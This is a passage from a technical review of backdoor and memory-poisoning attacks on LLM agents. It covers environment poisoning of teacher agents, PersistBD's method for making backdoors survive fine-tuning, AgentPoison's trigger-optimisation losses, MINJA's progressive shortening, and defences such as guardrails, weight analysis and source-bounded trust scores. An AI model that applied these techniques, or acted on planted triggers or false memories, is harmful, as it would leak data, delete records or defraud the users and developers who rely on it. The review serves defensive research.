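where $t$ is the trigger, $j$ is the injected instruction, $\pi_\sigma$ is the teacher and $a^{\dagger}$ is the action the attacker wants. The teacher reads the page and takes that action. The developer's software saves the observation and the action as a training example, just as it saves everything else the teacher does. The attacker never needs access to the dataset, because the developer's own system writes the poisoned record.

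A prompt injection normally stops affecting an agent when the task ends and the page leaves its context. Here, the teacher model's mistake stays in the records as an example of good work. Fine-tuning on those records gives the student model a lasting tendency to repeat the action whenever it reads similar text.

In the WebArena experiment, the teacher agents were built on Llama 3.1 70B. Another copy of the model described the apparent goal of each run, and another discarded runs that made little sense. Even so, 1,242 poisoned samples out of about 54,000 passed both steps. On τ-Bench, a compromised tool produced 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000.

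The attack success rates of 100% and 91.7% overstate the effect of the training, because the injected instruction was itself the trigger. The student read the full instruction again during testing, and some models obey such an instruction without any special training. Boisvert and colleagues found success rates of 17% on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before fine-tuning. The training therefore turned an injection that sometimes worked into one that nearly always did. The experiment does not show that the student would react to a harmless-looking trigger without the instruction. Such a trigger would be much harder to spot.

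The researchers also placed the injection on pages the teacher was going to visit. A real attacker would have to get the teacher to visit the injected pages often enough to produce hundreds of records, and the student would have to encounter the same text again after deployment.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that backdoors triggered by cues such as the year stated in the prompt could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

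Boisvert and colleagues tested this for agents by fine-tuning heavily poisoned models on clean data. On τ-Bench, attack success stayed above 90% after as many as 5,000 clean samples. On WebArena, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training data.

In Zhan and colleagues' tests on coding agents, by contrast, clean fine-tuning cut attack success from 100% to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that their developer trained for longer, making 3,000 updates to the weights. The largest τ-Bench run comes to about 300 updates, each much smaller than those that had installed the backdoor. This difference in training does not obviously explain the WebArena result, so the backdoors probably differed in durability too.

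Zhan and colleagues offer an explanation of what makes one durable. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the hidden behaviour. A single step of clean training, of size $\eta$, changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ and the loss to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

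$G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in broadly similar directions, their product is positive, and a training step that improves the agent's normal work also strengthens the backdoor; if they point in opposing directions, the step weakens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and if normal training happens to move the weights in a direction that also lowers the backdoor loss.

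An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive the developer's fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, trains a backdoored model further before release, using the attacker's own clean records to predict the effect of the developer's records. After the developer's fine-tuning, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time with PersistBD and 20% without it. For the largest model, the rates were 37% and 7%. The attacker had not seen the developer's data but knew what kind of tasks the agent would do and what software would run it.

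Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did almost nothing to remove the backdoors in either study. In Boisvert and colleagues' test, it raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left attack success at 99.6%. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, no model's attack success changed by more than two percentage points. As in Kerkoporta, the likely reason is that the trigger never appeared during this training.

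Poor performance can still reveal a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 101 of 300 coding tasks before they installed the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, a drop that anyone comparing it with the original would have noticed. Their smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the backdoor, so the same comparison would have shown nothing wrong.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor with a known one

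A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, but usually only the attacker knows it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues tested a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The developer installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

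They used Qwen3 8B on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers included cities, languages and a range of network addresses, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money. They also trained the model to announce when it had recognised a trigger, so that they could measure recognition separately from action. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. Installing it, before any unlearning, had these effects on the original:

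| Outcome | Cases | What the original trigger still did |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Almost nothing |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model usually recognised it but almost never took the original action |
| Partly intact | 10 | Something between these outcomes |
| Intact | 15 | The original attack succeeded at least half the time |

If "rerouted" means that the old trigger now sets off the new backdoor's action, it fits only 8 of the 19 cases, where this happened in at least half of trials. In most of those 8, the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. When the types matched, the original backdoor never survived intact.

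The unlearning stage removed most of what was left. Training the model to continue the user's task when the second trigger appeared brought the original attack's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action did so in 14 of 18 runs.

An attacker could make backdoors harder to remove by installing several at once. When a model had two to four, adding a new one erased only 36% of them. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on which model had written the poisoned records. Researchers recreated five surviving backdoors with records from a different model, and four then disappeared.

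All these results come from deliberately planting and unlearning a second backdoor in one model and one test environment, not from ordinary clean training. In practice, a developer who does not know the original trigger cannot tell which outcome they got. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, concludes that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

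### Finding a backdoor in data, weights or behaviour

Screening the training data would catch backdoors earliest. Boisvert and colleagues tried four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned samples. The best, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench data, because customer records contain many addresses and card details.

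Environment poisoning leaves a visible instruction in the data, and one guardrail, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples without flagging any clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because direct poisoning began to work at 225 samples. But direct poisoning needed 454 samples to reach a 99.1% success rate, and they report no retraining on the screened data, so the screening might have weakened the attack considerably. On τ-Bench, the best guardrail missed 158 of 200 poisoned samples and flagged half of the clean ones. Guardrails that monitored the running agent did little to stop the environment attack. On WebArena, the better of the two tested cut the attack's success rate only from 91.7% to 84.6%, and on τ-Bench neither had any effect.

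Defenders can also inspect a model's weights. The detector Watch the Weights compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, finds the main directions in which the weights have changed, and flags inputs that interact unusually with those directions. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena samples, so its alarms barely distinguished attacks from harmless inputs. The researchers attribute this to calibration data that differed from the test tasks.

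Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with two other methods. One samples the model's responses with more randomness than usual, which can make the model take a hidden action without its trigger. It requires only the published weights and a way to recognise a suspicious call. The other compares the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which a site that hosts models could do but most users could not. The attacker can make the sampling method less effective through reinforcement learning, which at one setting roughly halved how often the smaller model ran the hidden command without its trigger, from 1.28% to 0.66%.

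Reese and colleagues describe a similar trade-off across their programme. Weight analysis is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was arguably their most successful method, but it takes far more computation. It is also impractical for large language models because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

A company that uses several models might prefer to monitor agents' behaviour. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) trained classifiers on 51 features of an agent's activity, such as how long its steps took and which tools it used. It used 1,198 runs from six models, half of them with a backdoor. A classifier trained on one model was 92.7% accurate on that model but 49.2% accurate on the others, no better than chance. Training on all six models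 raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as an input raised it to 90.6%.

Sanna simulated the backdoors by putting malicious examples in the agent's instructions and altering its tools, so the results may not apply to backdoors in the model's weights. Even at about 90% accuracy, false alarms would be a problem. Sanna estimates that if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions involved a backdoor, the system would miss about 7 of those 100 sessions and flag about 700 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real.

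### Who could do this, and what provenance checks would stop

A provenance check establishes where a model or dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it since. How much the check helps against a backdoor depends on how the backdoor entered the supply chain.

| Route | Who could use it | Who would be exposed | What a provenance check could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can publish on a large scale | Developers who train on web data, and everyone who builds on their models | Help a developer exclude or limit anonymous text |
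| A published model | Anyone who can fine-tune and upload one | Developers who adapt it and people who run it | Reveal an altered copy, but not a dishonest publisher |
| Training records | A data supplier, a contractor or someone who shares a dataset | Developers who use the records | Rule out unknown suppliers and trace a bad batch |
| A web page or tool | Its owner, or someone who can edit it | Developers whose teacher agents collect records there | Very little, unless it covers every page and tool the teacher used |

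Publishing a model gives the attacker the most control, since they can choose the trigger, test the backdoor and prepare it to survive further training. But they still have to persuade people to use the model. A digital signature or file hash would prevent someone from passing off a modified copy as a well-known model, but it would not help if the original publisher had installed the backdoor. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same limit for the add-on skills that agents download, because a hash does not show what a malicious skill does once an agent uses it.

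An attacker needs a trusted position to poison data directly, but not necessarily a senior one. On τ-Bench, a contractor who contributed one record in 40 could have installed the backdoor. Checks on suppliers would deter some attackers and, if someone noticed the problem, help a developer find the rest of a bad batch.

With environment poisoning, the records would pass an ordinary provenance check because they came from the developer's own teacher. For a useful check, the developer would have to log every page and tool result the teacher read and decide which to trust. Limiting the teacher to approved sites would prevent most of this poisoning, but the data would lose some of the variety that makes unsupervised collection attractive.

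Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with testing before deployment, filtering and continuous monitoring. Hu and colleagues consider controlling the agent's actions the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee that data is clean. The agent still has to run the attacker's command, whatever the trigger, so a sandbox, a list of permitted commands or a person who approves risky ones can stop the attack.

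## Planting false records in an agent's memory

Some agents keep records of finished tasks and use the most similar ones as examples for a new request, so they tend to repeat what they did before. The coding agent from the invoice example might save each script that worked, along with the request that prompted it. If an attacker adds a record of a similar script that also sends the invoices to an outside server, the agent may copy that step the next time someone asks for an invoice script. Unlike a backdoor trained into the weights, the false record leaves the model unchanged, so inspecting the model would not reveal the attack.

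How hard the attack is depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can write to the memory store can add any case directly, while an ordinary user has to lead the agent into recording the false case.

### An attacker who can write to the store

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can add a few records to an agent's memory or knowledge base. They consider this realistic when another company hosts that data, or when the agent relies on pages that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attacker also chooses a trigger phrase and includes it in the planted records. For the attack to work, the victim's request must contain the same phrase.

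The attacker has two goals: requests with the trigger should go wrong, and all others should go right. In the notation introduced earlier, $\rho(M,q)$ is the set of records that the agent retrieves from memory $M$ for request $q$. The attacker looks for a trigger $x$ that makes both of these averages as high as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\bigl(\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus x,\ \rho(M_x,\,q\oplus x))=a_m\bigr)\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\bigl(\mathrm{LLM}(q,\ \rho(M_x,\,q))=a_b\bigr)\bigr]$$

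Here $q\oplus x$ is the request with the trigger inserted, $M_x$ is the memory after the attacker has planted the records, $a_m$ is the malicious action and $a_b$ is the correct one. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each average is a success rate.

Maximising these rates directly is difficult, because the trigger affects both which records the agent retrieves and what the model does with them. Chen and colleagues instead searched for a trigger that moves any request containing it into a part of the embedding space that genuine records do not occupy. They scored each candidate with two losses, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

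$$\mathcal{L}_{uni}(x)=-\frac{1}{N\,|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-c_n\rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\lVert E(q\oplus x)-\bar{E}(x)\rVert$$

$E$ converts a text into its embedding, $Q$ is a sample of ordinary requests, $c_1,\dots,c_N$ are the centres of the clusters that genuine records form, and $\bar{E}(x)$ is the average embedding of the requests with the trigger. The uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{uni}$ is the negative of the average distance from these requests to the genuine clusters, so lowering it pushes them away from genuine records. Lowering the compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ pulls them closer together. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they end up in the same place.

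### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with an ordinary record at (1, 0), a planted record at (0, 1) and the triggered request at (0.28, 0.96). These points all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the triggered request and the planted record, it is 0.28 × 0 + 0.96 × 1 = 0.96.

| Request | Similarity to the ordinary record (1, 0) | Similarity to the planted record (0, 1) |
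|---|---|---|
| Plain request (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Triggered request (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 |

An agent that retrieves one record will choose the ordinary record for the plain request and the planted record for the triggered one. The plain request is about 0.28 from the ordinary record and the triggered request is 1.2 from it, so adding the trigger lowers this request's contribution to the uniqueness loss from −0.28 to −1.2. The planted record is stored under a request that also contains the trigger, and the two triggered requests are close together, with a compactness loss of about 0.14.

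Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Agents also often retrieve several records, and if only one is planted, the others still show the model the correct way to handle the request.

### Two constraints on the trigger

The search minimises $\mathcal{L}_{uni}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. A trigger that only controlled retrieval could still fail, because the model might ignore the planted cases or a filter might reject a request that looks like gibberish. Chen and colleagues therefore added two constraints, $\mathcal{L}_{tar}\le\eta_{tar}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{coh}\le\eta_{coh}$, with

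$$\mathcal{L}_{tar}(x)=-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p\bigl(a_m\mid q\oplus x,\ \rho(M_x,\,q\oplus x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{coh}(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_b\bigl(w_i\mid w_{<i}\bigr).$$

The target constraint requires that the model be likely to take the malicious action after reading the retrieved records. The paper sets $\eta_{tar}$ to 0.8, which presumably means a probability of at least 80%, because the loss as written is never positive and so would always meet the limit. The coherence constraint covers every token in the request, $w_1,\dots,w_T$. A small language model, GPT-2, estimates how predictable each token is ($p_b$), so triggers that read naturally are more likely to meet the limit.

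The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's job, replaces one token at a time and keeps the best candidates. It can also keep a candidate that misses the target constraint's threshold if that candidate improves on the previous round.

### What AgentPoison achieved

Chen and colleagues tested three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements, a ReAct agent answers questions that take several steps of reasoning, and EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records. The table averages the results for each agent over two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever.

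| Agent | Records in the store | Planted records | Harmful outcome | Retrieval success | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 23,000 | 20 | The car leaves its safe path | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct | 10,000 | 4 | A wrong or unhelpful answer | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| EHRAgent | 700 | 2 | A command that deletes patient data | 98.4% | 61.6% |

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80% on each agent. That figure fits only retrieval, which averaged 81.2% across all three agents, and the question-answering agent fell short of it even on retrieval. The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of triggered runs. The introduction reports the two measures separately, giving 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end. The abstract also puts the share of planted records below 0.1%, but two records out of 700 is almost 0.3%.

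Even the 62.6% end-to-end rate includes some harmful outcomes that occurred without both a successful retrieval and the intended action. The agents took the intended action after 59.4% of successful retrievals, so the end-to-end rate would be about 48% if harm required both steps. For the ReAct agent, any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, including ordinary mistakes, and with Llama 3 it got only about half of the questions right before the attack. The EHRAgent results are harder to explain. In one Llama 3 configuration, the agent stated the planned deletion in 7.7% of successful retrievals but issued the delete command in 68.9% of all triggered runs. It may have copied the command from the planted cases without copying the reasoning.

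Retrieval counted as successful only if every record the agent retrieved was a planted one. This strict standard is hard to reconcile with the 62% retrieval rate the paper reports for a single planted record, unless the agents in that test retrieved only one record each.

Performance on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points, so the attacker met the second goal. The planted driving cases would also have passed a careful review, because they were genuine cases in which stopping was the right decision, and the attacker had only added the trigger phrase. The agent learned from them to associate the phrase with stopping.

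With GPT-3.5 and one of the retrievers, removing the uniqueness loss cut retrieval success on the question-answering agent from 65.5% to 25.5%, and removing the compactness loss cut it to 38.6%. Triggers built for one embedding model also worked on others, which helps an attacker who doesn't know which one the agent uses.

Two defences had limited effect on the driving and question-answering agents. Filtering out unnatural requests left the attack's end-to-end success rate at 47.2% for the driving agent and 61.2% for the question-answering agent, and rephrasing requests left it at 50% and 62%. Rephrasing worked much better on EHRAgent, where it cut the attack's success rate from 58.3% to 17%. That result is in the paper's appendix but not in its main comparison of defences.

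### An ordinary user who shares the memory

AgentPoison requires direct access to memory, which *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* calls a strong assumption, and it also needs its trigger to appear in someone else's request. Dong and colleagues dropped both requirements in their attack, MINJA. Their attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies. The attack relies on a term that victims already use, such as a patient's ID number, instead of a planted phrase. The attacker wants the agent to answer questions about that patient with another patient's data.

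This attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory, or if the attacker takes over the victim's account. Sharing is common because a case solved for one user can help another. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of workplace assistants in Slack, where one agent serves everyone in a channel and builds up a shared memory.

The attacker must first give the agent a reason to answer a question about patient A with data about patient B. Dong and colleagues do this with bridging steps, short pieces of reasoning that make the switch look sensible, such as a claim that A's records are now stored under B's number. The attacker adds text to an ordinary request to make the agent reason this way, and the agent saves the request and its reasoning as a completed case.

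A request with this extra text doesn't look much like a real user's request, so the agent might not retrieve it later. The attacker therefore sends the request again and again, removing a little more of the text each time. Dong and colleagues call this progressive shortening. If $a$ is the ordinary request and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the added pieces of text, the stored requests change as follows:

$$(a, r_1,\dots,r_n)\ \rightarrow\ (a, r_1,\dots,r_{n-1})\ \rightarrow\ \cdots\ \rightarrow\ (a)$$

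Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier cases, finds the bridging steps in them and repeats the pattern. The memory ends up containing an ordinary-looking request paired with the wrong reasoning. In a test on three pairs of terms, leaving out the shortening lowered injection success from 93.3% to 75.6%, but attack success only from 87.8% to 82.2%.

| Agent and task | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
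|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patients in MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medications in eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

These results average to the figures given earlier, 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. Some of the attacks would be more useful to an attacker than others. In the question-answering test, the planted cases taught the agent to shift its answer four letters along the alphabet, which turns B into F on a test with only four options. A user would notice that at once, but might not notice data from the wrong patient.

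The attacker's requests were hard to detect without knowing what to look for. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag requests that redirected one patient's data to another. The model caught 261 of 270 attack requests on the two hospital datasets but none of the 225 aimed at the other agents. When asked to flag anything risky, it caught 82 of those 225, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on MIMIC-III.

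### When genuine records compete with false ones

In MINJA's experiments, the agents' memories held few genuine records that could be retrieved instead of the planted cases. EHRAgent started with four genuine records and the other agents with none. Other users sent 30 or 50 ordinary requests during the attack, but none mentioned the victim term. The attacker sent 10 or 15 requests per pair of terms, each in several versions. When a victim asked about the targeted patient, the agent was therefore likely to retrieve the attacker's cases, because they were the only ones about that patient.

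Dong and colleagues tested part of this by increasing the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On the other hospital dataset it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. They suggest that MIMIC-III requests are short and similar across patients, so genuine cases about other patients can take the place of the planted ones.

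In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent with 50 wordings of the attacker's text. They first ran it with an empty memory, then went further by storing six genuine records beforehand, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine records | Injection success, six genuine records |
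|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% | 99.95% |

The two models resisted in different ways. GPT-4o mini mostly failed to produce the corrupted cases, while Llama accepted nearly all of them but followed the genuine examples when it answered the victim.

The drop is large, but the experiment used only one pair of patients and one target question, and its design favoured the genuine records. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so every extra word in a planted request made it a worse match. MINJA's agents compared embeddings instead. The attacker also stored only two cases, both still containing some of the added text, so the attack never reached the fully shortened request that MINJA relies on. Doubling the number of cases to four made little difference.

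When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o mini and 27.27% on Llama. Two genuine cases make up most of three retrieved records, but only a fifth of ten. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital system with millions of records to be much harder to attack. That seems plausible for patients with a long history in the system, but less so for a new patient, about whom the memory may contain nothing genuine. The difficulty depends on how many genuine records resemble the victim's request, which the total size of the memory indicates only roughly.

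### Memories that rewrite what they store

AgentPoison and MINJA also assume that the agent stores cases with little filtering or rewriting. Many newer memory systems pick out the facts that seem important, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues argue in *MemPoison* that this processing defeats the older attacks, because the system may drop the trigger, change its wording or store it separately from the malicious content.

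They then designed an attack to survive rewriting. It puts the trigger and the malicious content in one statement, so that the system is likely to keep them together. It also makes the trigger resemble a name, because models usually leave names unchanged when they rewrite text. The attack succeeded up to 95% of the time. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a single interaction was enough to attack several memory systems reliably, without permission to read or edit the memory. Rewriting therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't plan for it.

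An agent won't necessarily follow a false record stored in its memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested forged accounts of past successes on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw stored them in 31.67% of trials and HERMES in 73.33%. In later sessions, OpenClaw acted on 11.72% of the stored records and HERMES on 35.45%. Overall, the attack worked in about 4% of trials on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw must search for a record before using it.

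### How memory attacks compare with other attacks

In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng and colleagues ran attacks on planning, memory and tools in the same software, using newer models than the original studies. The GPT figures given earlier, 43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools, are average attack success rates for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on coding, question answering and driving. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes them as rates at which triggers persisted.

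The averages leave out the fourth task, web shopping, where most attacks on GPT-4o mini failed. Including its results would lower the figures to about 37%, 68% and 52%. Memory would still come first, but the averages don't show how much success depends on the task and the model. The table shows the success rate of AgentPoison alone.

| Model | Coding | Question answering | Driving | Web shopping |
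|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 48.9% | 92.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.5% | 45.2% | 82.9% | Not tested |

On web shopping, all three memory attacks failed completely against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a planning attack succeeded 97.39% of the time. The same memory attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 86.67% to 97.44% of the time on the same task. Someone who tested only one model on one task could conclude that poisoned memory is harmless or that it nearly always works.

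The ranking of the three stages also depends on which attacks represent them. For the GPT models, the planning figure comes from one attack, BadChain. The tool figure combines two attacks with very different success rates, 84.78% and 17.83% on question answering with GPT-5 mini. Memory attacks were not the most successful against every model family. Across the DeepSeek models, they averaged 38.91%, compared with 42.20% for attacks on tools.

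Feng and colleagues simulate an attack by replacing one part of the agent with a compromised version. Their results therefore show what can happen once an attacker has access to that part, but don't measure how hard it is to gain that access. An ordinary user may be unable to carry out a memory attack with a 78% success rate if the memory is private.

### Scoring records for trust

One defence is to estimate how trustworthy each record is and keep only the best. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave every candidate record a score from 0 to 1, based on checks such as whether its code was safe, whether it was relevant to the request and whether it contained known signs of poisoning. The system stored only records with high scores, lowered the scores as records aged and ignored any that fell below a threshold. One check compared the agent's answer with the correct answer from the dataset, which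 an agent in real use would not have.

The results depended on which model judged the records. With GPT-4o mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, so the agent was safe but had no memory to learn from. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records and gave each a perfect score, but 54 of those 82 were poisoned. The retrieval threshold could not filter out the poisoned records later because they scored as highly as the genuine ones.

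Scores based on a record's content have a basic weakness, which is that the attacker writes the content. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, estimated reliability from how certain a statement sounded and found that a confidently worded false one scored 0.96. Singh's alternative limits the score by the source:

$$\text{trust}=\min(\text{trust in the source},\ \text{trust in the content})$$

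If the system gives an anonymous source a trust of 0.2, for example, a false record from that source cannot score above 0.2, however convincing it sounds. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, this rule kept the attack's success rate at 0%, while simpler memories failed every time.

A defence's success depends partly on how it combines a record's similarity score with trust in its source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a defence that adds a bonus for trusted sources to each record's similarity score. In one experiment, it did no better than no defence. The paper concludes that, with the similarities it measured, no size of bonus is usable, because an untrusted record could never outrank even a moderately similar trusted one, which would shut out useful records along with harmful ones. A separate filter that screened the records' content rejected none of the 360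 poisoned memories.

A defence called A-MemGuard compares records with one another and looks for any whose reasoning disagrees with that of similar records. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this works when the attacker has planted only a few records. An attacker who plants many consistent forgeries can make them the majority, so that the genuine records look like the exceptions.

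Limiting trust by source avoids that problem, but only if the system remembers where information came from. Suppose the research agent in the invoice example summarises an anonymous web page and the coding agent saves the summary. If the system records the research agent as the source, it will trust the page's claims more than it should. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and tests it on eight models. Laundered attacks got past content-based trust scoring 68% of the time. The study's design, which ties a record's authority to its original source, blocked every direct and laundered attack without blocking legitimate actions. Singh's rule needs the same kind of tracking, which Singh describes but did not build.

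## Instructions an agent saves from what it reads

Most of the memory attacks described so far need write access to the memory store or an account with the agent. An attacker with neither can still put an instruction in an email or web page for the agent to read. If the agent saves that instruction to its memory, it carries over into later sessions.

For this to work, the agent has to read the text, write it to memory, retrieve it during a later task and act on it. Suppose the research agent in the invoice example reads a false statement on a page that the accounts department now copies all invoices to an outside auditor, and the system saves this as a fact about the department. A month later, someone asks for a script that emails invoices. The system retrieves the note, and the coding agent adds the auditor's address. If the system then saves a record of that session, the record becomes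 a precedent for the false rule.

### How the text gets into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four ways agents write to memory. An agent may save something because it reads a text containing an instruction to do so, or because it has standing instructions from the operator to keep anything that seems useful. The surrounding software may summarise a long session and store the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

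The study describes six classes of attack on these channels and tests them on the agents OpenClaw and HERMES. In the table, "acted on" is the share of stored instructions that influenced a follow-up session.

| Attack | Why the agent saves the text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | It tells the agent to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
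| Conditional command | It takes effect when the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition | Repeated claims look important in a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible fact | It looks like useful knowledge | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | It looks like a record of past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Malicious skill | The attacker's step becomes part of a procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |

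Multiplying the two rates gives the conditional command an end-to-end success rate of about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Besides the freer saving and automatic loading described earlier, HERMES starts summarising at only 2,200 characters.

Plausible facts and false precedents are hard to filter because they contain no command. PromptArmor, the best of four injection detectors in the study, caught 84.44% of attacks that used commands or repetition but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary content. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) found a larger gap with emails and calendar invitations. A version of PromptArmor caught 85% of payloads that contained commands, but only 6% of those that contained false facts or polite requests.

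Torres and colleagues tried their attack, GhostWriter, on assistants built with five memory systems and four models. The assistants stored about 98% of the payloads, and the attack changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. One email claimed that a colleague had a new address, so when the assistant was later asked to write to that colleague, it sent the message to the attacker.

### Following one poisoned text through later tasks

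Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues built MemoryDojo to measure how a single poisoned text affects an agent over many sessions. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking or Slack. The researchers add the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and do not intervene again. Each later session starts with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieves. The attacker's goals are easy to check, such as a $10 transfer to a specific account or a recommendation for a specific hotel.

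The share of later tasks affected depends on two rates:

$$\text{tasks affected}=\text{retrieval rate}\times\text{action rate after retrieval}$$

With a memory system called A-MEM, the agent retrieved the poisoned text during later tasks 89.84% of the time and acted on it in 23.39% of those cases. The attack therefore succeeded in about 21% of all runs, counting runs in which the system never stored the text as failures.

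The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain. The last column shows the effect of poison optimised for each memory system.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Affected, optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 9.31% |
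| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 29.76% |

Torres and colleagues report a much higher share, 60%, but they tested each payload with a request chosen to match it. MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many that have little to do with the attacker's goal.

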